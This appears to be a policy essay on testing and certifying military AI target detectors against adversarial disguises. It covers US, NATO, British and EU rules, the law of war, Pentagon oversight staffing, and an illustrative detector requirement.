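The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write part of the 2023 directive into law by making the existing review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, and create a repository for reports of failures and near misses. The same year's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.

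By mid-November the House had passed its own version of the bill by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up the committee's text, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills will expire if Congress does not finish before 3 January 2027.

### Why accident tables fit an opponent badly

Directive 3000.09 refers developers to MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, which does contain numbers. It classifies the severity of accidents as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. A catastrophic accident is one that could kill or permanently disable someone, or cause at least $10 million of damage. It also has five levels of probability, plus a sixth for hazards that designers have eliminated. An appendix suggests figures for the chance of an accident over the life of one item.

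| Probability level | Chance over an item's life | Risk if the accident is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium |

Someone must formally accept any remaining risk, and a greater risk requires a more senior person. A programme manager can normally accept a medium risk.

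The table works well for a cracked fuel pipe, because pipes crack at a fairly steady rate and engineers can count past failures. An enemy's disguise has no such rate. Suppose analysts think there is a 1 in 50 chance that an enemy has a pattern that would hide 80 per cent of its launchers. The average chance that the pattern hides a given launcher is then 1.6 per cent, which falls under "probable" in the table. An analyst who relied on history would find no documented combat loss from an adversarial example and might choose "improbable", three levels lower. Neither entry shows that the misses would all happen together.

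Fixing a weakness also has a different effect when an enemy can choose which weakness to exploit. Engineers who replace half of the defective pipes can expect about half as many leaks, but retraining a detector against one of an enemy's two good disguises may not reduce the number of missed launchers at all, because the enemy can use the other.

The standard is also limited to unintentional harm. It covers a wrongful shot, but not the deaths of soldiers killed by a missile from a launcher the detector missed, because the enemy intended those deaths.

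MIL-STD-882E partly recognises the problem with probabilities. It states that developers cannot judge software risk on severity and probability alone, since they can seldom estimate how often a software function will fail. It instead sets the amount of analysis and testing by the severity of a possible accident and the degree of control the software has. Software that controls a lethal weapon without human intervention gets the most thorough analysis and testing, including analysis of its code. But reading a neural network's code reveals little about which vehicles it will mislabel, because that depends on millions of parameters.

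A better table for attacks would replace the probability column with one for the effort an attacker needs. Laboratories that certify smart cards already rate attacks by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment they require. A cardboard box that defeats a detector would get the worst rating because it takes so little effort, even if no enemy had ever used one.

Research could supply the evidence for such ratings. DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) looked for defences against broad classes of attack instead of one known method. The programme ended in 2024, and its most usable products were shared tools for testing models, including a platform called Armory, which DARPA passed to the Pentagon's AI office. These tools make attacks easier to repeat and compare, but they do not guarantee that a model will resist new attacks.

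A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is more relevant. It aims to build a model red team that attacks AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones with physical, electronic and cyber methods as well as optimised inputs. Its trials could measure the attack rates that the tests on Jeeps and parked cars left uncertain, though the Pentagon will probably keep some of the results secret.

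### NATO, British and European rules

NATO allies adopted principles for responsible military AI in 2021 and kept them when they revised their AI strategy in 2024. The principles require well-defined uses and testing for safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life. The strategy also commits allies to protecting AI from interference and manipulation. It sets no maximum error rate and leaves certification largely to national procedures.

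Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It builds on a 2022 policy that requires systems to perform within acceptable limits, which the ministry must review when it uses a system in a new setting. British military safety standards also call for a safety case, a type of assurance case that gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The format suits the narrow claims that testing can support, because a developer can state which disguises the evidence covers. But even a well-argued safety case can omit a disguise that an enemy has kept for wartime.

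The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 15 requires measures against inputs designed to make a model err, and it names adversarial examples. Developers must also state the tested levels of accuracy and robustness in the instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of both but gives no figure.

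The EU AI Act covers security equipment unevenly. It classifies systems that search a crowd for wanted faces as high-risk, but not those that only confirm that a traveller matches a passport. Article 15 does not apply directly to airport baggage scanners, which have their own EU security law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it sets rules for AI in those scanners.

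These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review.

| Rule | Deliberate deception | Limit on errors under attack | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Countermeasures, spoofing and decoys | None | Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review |
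| MIL-STD-882E | No separate category | None; suggested figures cover accidents | Officials accept remaining risk |
| NATO principles | Interference and manipulation | None | Left to member states |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adversarial examples and poisoned data | None | Military systems excluded |

The Act also lets national authorities authorise a high-risk system before it has completed the normal approval procedure, for exceptional reasons such as public security. They may do so only if they conclude that the system meets the technical requirements, so Article 15 still applies.

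### What the law of war requires

The law of war applies regardless of any department's directive. Its central treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds all states.

The rule of distinction requires forces to attack only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. The rule of precautions requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. A classifier's label can be part of that verification. How far a commander can rely on it depends on what else they could feasibly check, so a label that is acceptable when an incoming missile is seconds away may be inadequate for a building put on a target list a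 week earlier.

The protocol also requires forces, in cases of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or house is not in military use. Likewise, under the Pentagon's law of war manual since 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Neither text expresses doubt as a probability. When it ratified the protocol, Britain stated that the presumption about people applies only to substantial doubt remaining after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. This leaves room for judgement but does not allow costs alone to set the threshold. The warship's threshold of 0.20, for instance, would be very hard to justify if some of the tracks could be airliners.

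Deceiving an enemy's classifier is usually lawful. The protocol expressly permits camouflage, decoys and misinformation, so a roof pattern that hides a launcher from a classifier has much the same legal status as a camouflage net. The protocol prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting them to believe that one has legal protection, for example by pretending to be a civilian. It is unclear whether it would be perfidy to use a pattern that makes software label a launcher as an ambulance when any person can see it is a launcher, because the protocol refers to gaining an adversary's confidence and its drafters had people in mind.

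Suppose an enemy puts a pattern on a school bus so that a detector classifies it as a missile launcher, and a drone destroys the bus. The enemy would probably have broken the law by deliberately exposing civilians to attack. But under the protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. The force that fired would still have to show that it did what was feasible to verify the target.

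Commanders are judged in law on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who made proper checks but was deceived by an unknown pattern may have broken no rule. Relying on the detector again is much harder to defend if the same pattern has already caused two wrongful strikes and the unit has been warned. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake is rarely a crime. However, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even when nobody is criminally liable. Records of alarms, checks and earlier failures are therefore legal evidence as well as engineering data.

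### Staffing and monitoring at the Pentagon

People have to turn general rules into tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Directive 3000.09 relies on that plan for its definition of "robust AI".

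The working council that coordinates the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority, and that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The department accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to address the staffing shortage and to give the council a formal charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

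The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four reported that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small share of the more than 300 under way. Still, the answers on monitoring are worrying, because a disguise that an adversary saves for wartime can be discovered only after a system enters service.

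### Faster fielding or stricter testing

The argument for speed is that delay also kills people. If a base has no working defence against drones, attacks get through during the year spent perfecting one. The January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption while competitors moved ahead.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone systems in a memo of 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials are to grant interim or time-limited approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and should normally finish legal reviews within ten days of getting the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the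 same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

Reusing a valid test makes sense, and according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. But whether reuse is sound depends largely on what counts as a material change. If the enemy adopts a new disguise, the old test may no longer apply, even though neither the defender's system nor its use has changed. Directive 3000.09 handles this better for the weapons it sends to senior review, because it lists new countermeasures as a reason to review them again.

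Advocates of stricter rules doubt that the remaining checks are strong enough. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 affirms legal rights in words only. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls for safeguards in the defence bill in its October 2026 article *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

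The future role of human approval is also in dispute. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine from April 2026. The revision anticipates AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

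How much testing is worth the delay depends partly on how quickly a force would notice a fault in service. Let *q* be the probability that a system has a serious flaw, *b* the monthly benefit of a sound system and *d* the monthly harm from a flawed one. Suppose a test takes *T* months and always finds the flaw, and that without the test the force would take *D* months to notice it and withdraw the system. Testing first is better when

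$$(1-q)\,T\,b < q\,D\,d$$

The left side is the expected benefit lost by waiting, and the right side is the expected harm avoided. If one system in ten has a flaw, and the flaw does five times as much harm per month as a system without it does good, testing is worthwhile when it takes less than about 56% of the time the force would take to notice the flaw. That justifies up to 6.7 months of testing if noticing would take a year, but only about 17 days if good monitoring would reveal the flaw in a month.

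Supporters of fast deployment therefore have a much stronger case when they also pay for monitoring and can withdraw a system quickly. Their case is weakest for automatic firing, where the first error may kill an aircraft's crew. The calculation justifies delay only for flaws that testers have a reasonable chance of finding.

### A sample requirement for a vehicle detector

The following requirement is an illustration and does not come from any government. It is for a hypothetical detector that searches drone video for missile launchers and sends every alarm to an analyst. The detector may not authorise a strike. The figures are for a day in which it searches 10,000 vehicles, about ten of them launchers, and analysts can check 120 alarms.

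| Item | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Misses in ordinary conditions | At most 10%; no more than 4 misses in 89 trials |
| Misses under attack | At most 30%; no more than 4 misses in 28 trials |
| False alarms on harmless vehicles | At most 1%; no more than 2 in 630 trials |
| False alarms on printed decoys | At most 5%; no more than 2 in 124 trials |
| Perturbation budget | A roof pattern up to 2.5 m wide, or a net over up to half the vehicle; up to 130 printed decoys |
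| Camera | 0.056 m per pixel or finer, within 60 degrees of vertical |
| Attacker's knowledge | All model parameters, but not the drone's route |
| Confidence | 95% for each limit, from independent trials in varied places and weather |
| Fallback | Mark unclear objects "unknown" and refer them; if the detector is suspended, search with another sensor |
| Retest trigger | A new model, camera, terrain or type of disguise; 4 misses among 10 launchers found by other means; or 12 months since the last test |
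| Waiver | One named official, in writing, for up to 30 days; analysts still check every alarm |

The limits on false alarms come from the analysts' capacity. At the permitted rates, harmless vehicles would cause about 100 alarms and the decoys would cause six or seven. Even if the detector also found all ten launchers, the total would be about 117. The decoys counted here are flat printed sheets, so full-size dummies could still fill the analysts' queue.

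A detector with a true miss rate of 30 per cent against disguised launchers would pass the attack test less than 5 per cent of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 10 per cent would pass about 86 per cent of the time. The red team should choose its most effective disguise in earlier trials, then use it in all 28 trials of the test, on several launchers or replicas.

The retest trigger is four misses in ten, rather than three as in the earlier suspension rule, because this detector may miss 10 per cent of launchers in ordinary conditions. At that rate, it would miss four or more in a set of ten only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Losing a drone to the enemy does not trigger a retest, because the test already assumes that the enemy knows the model's parameters.
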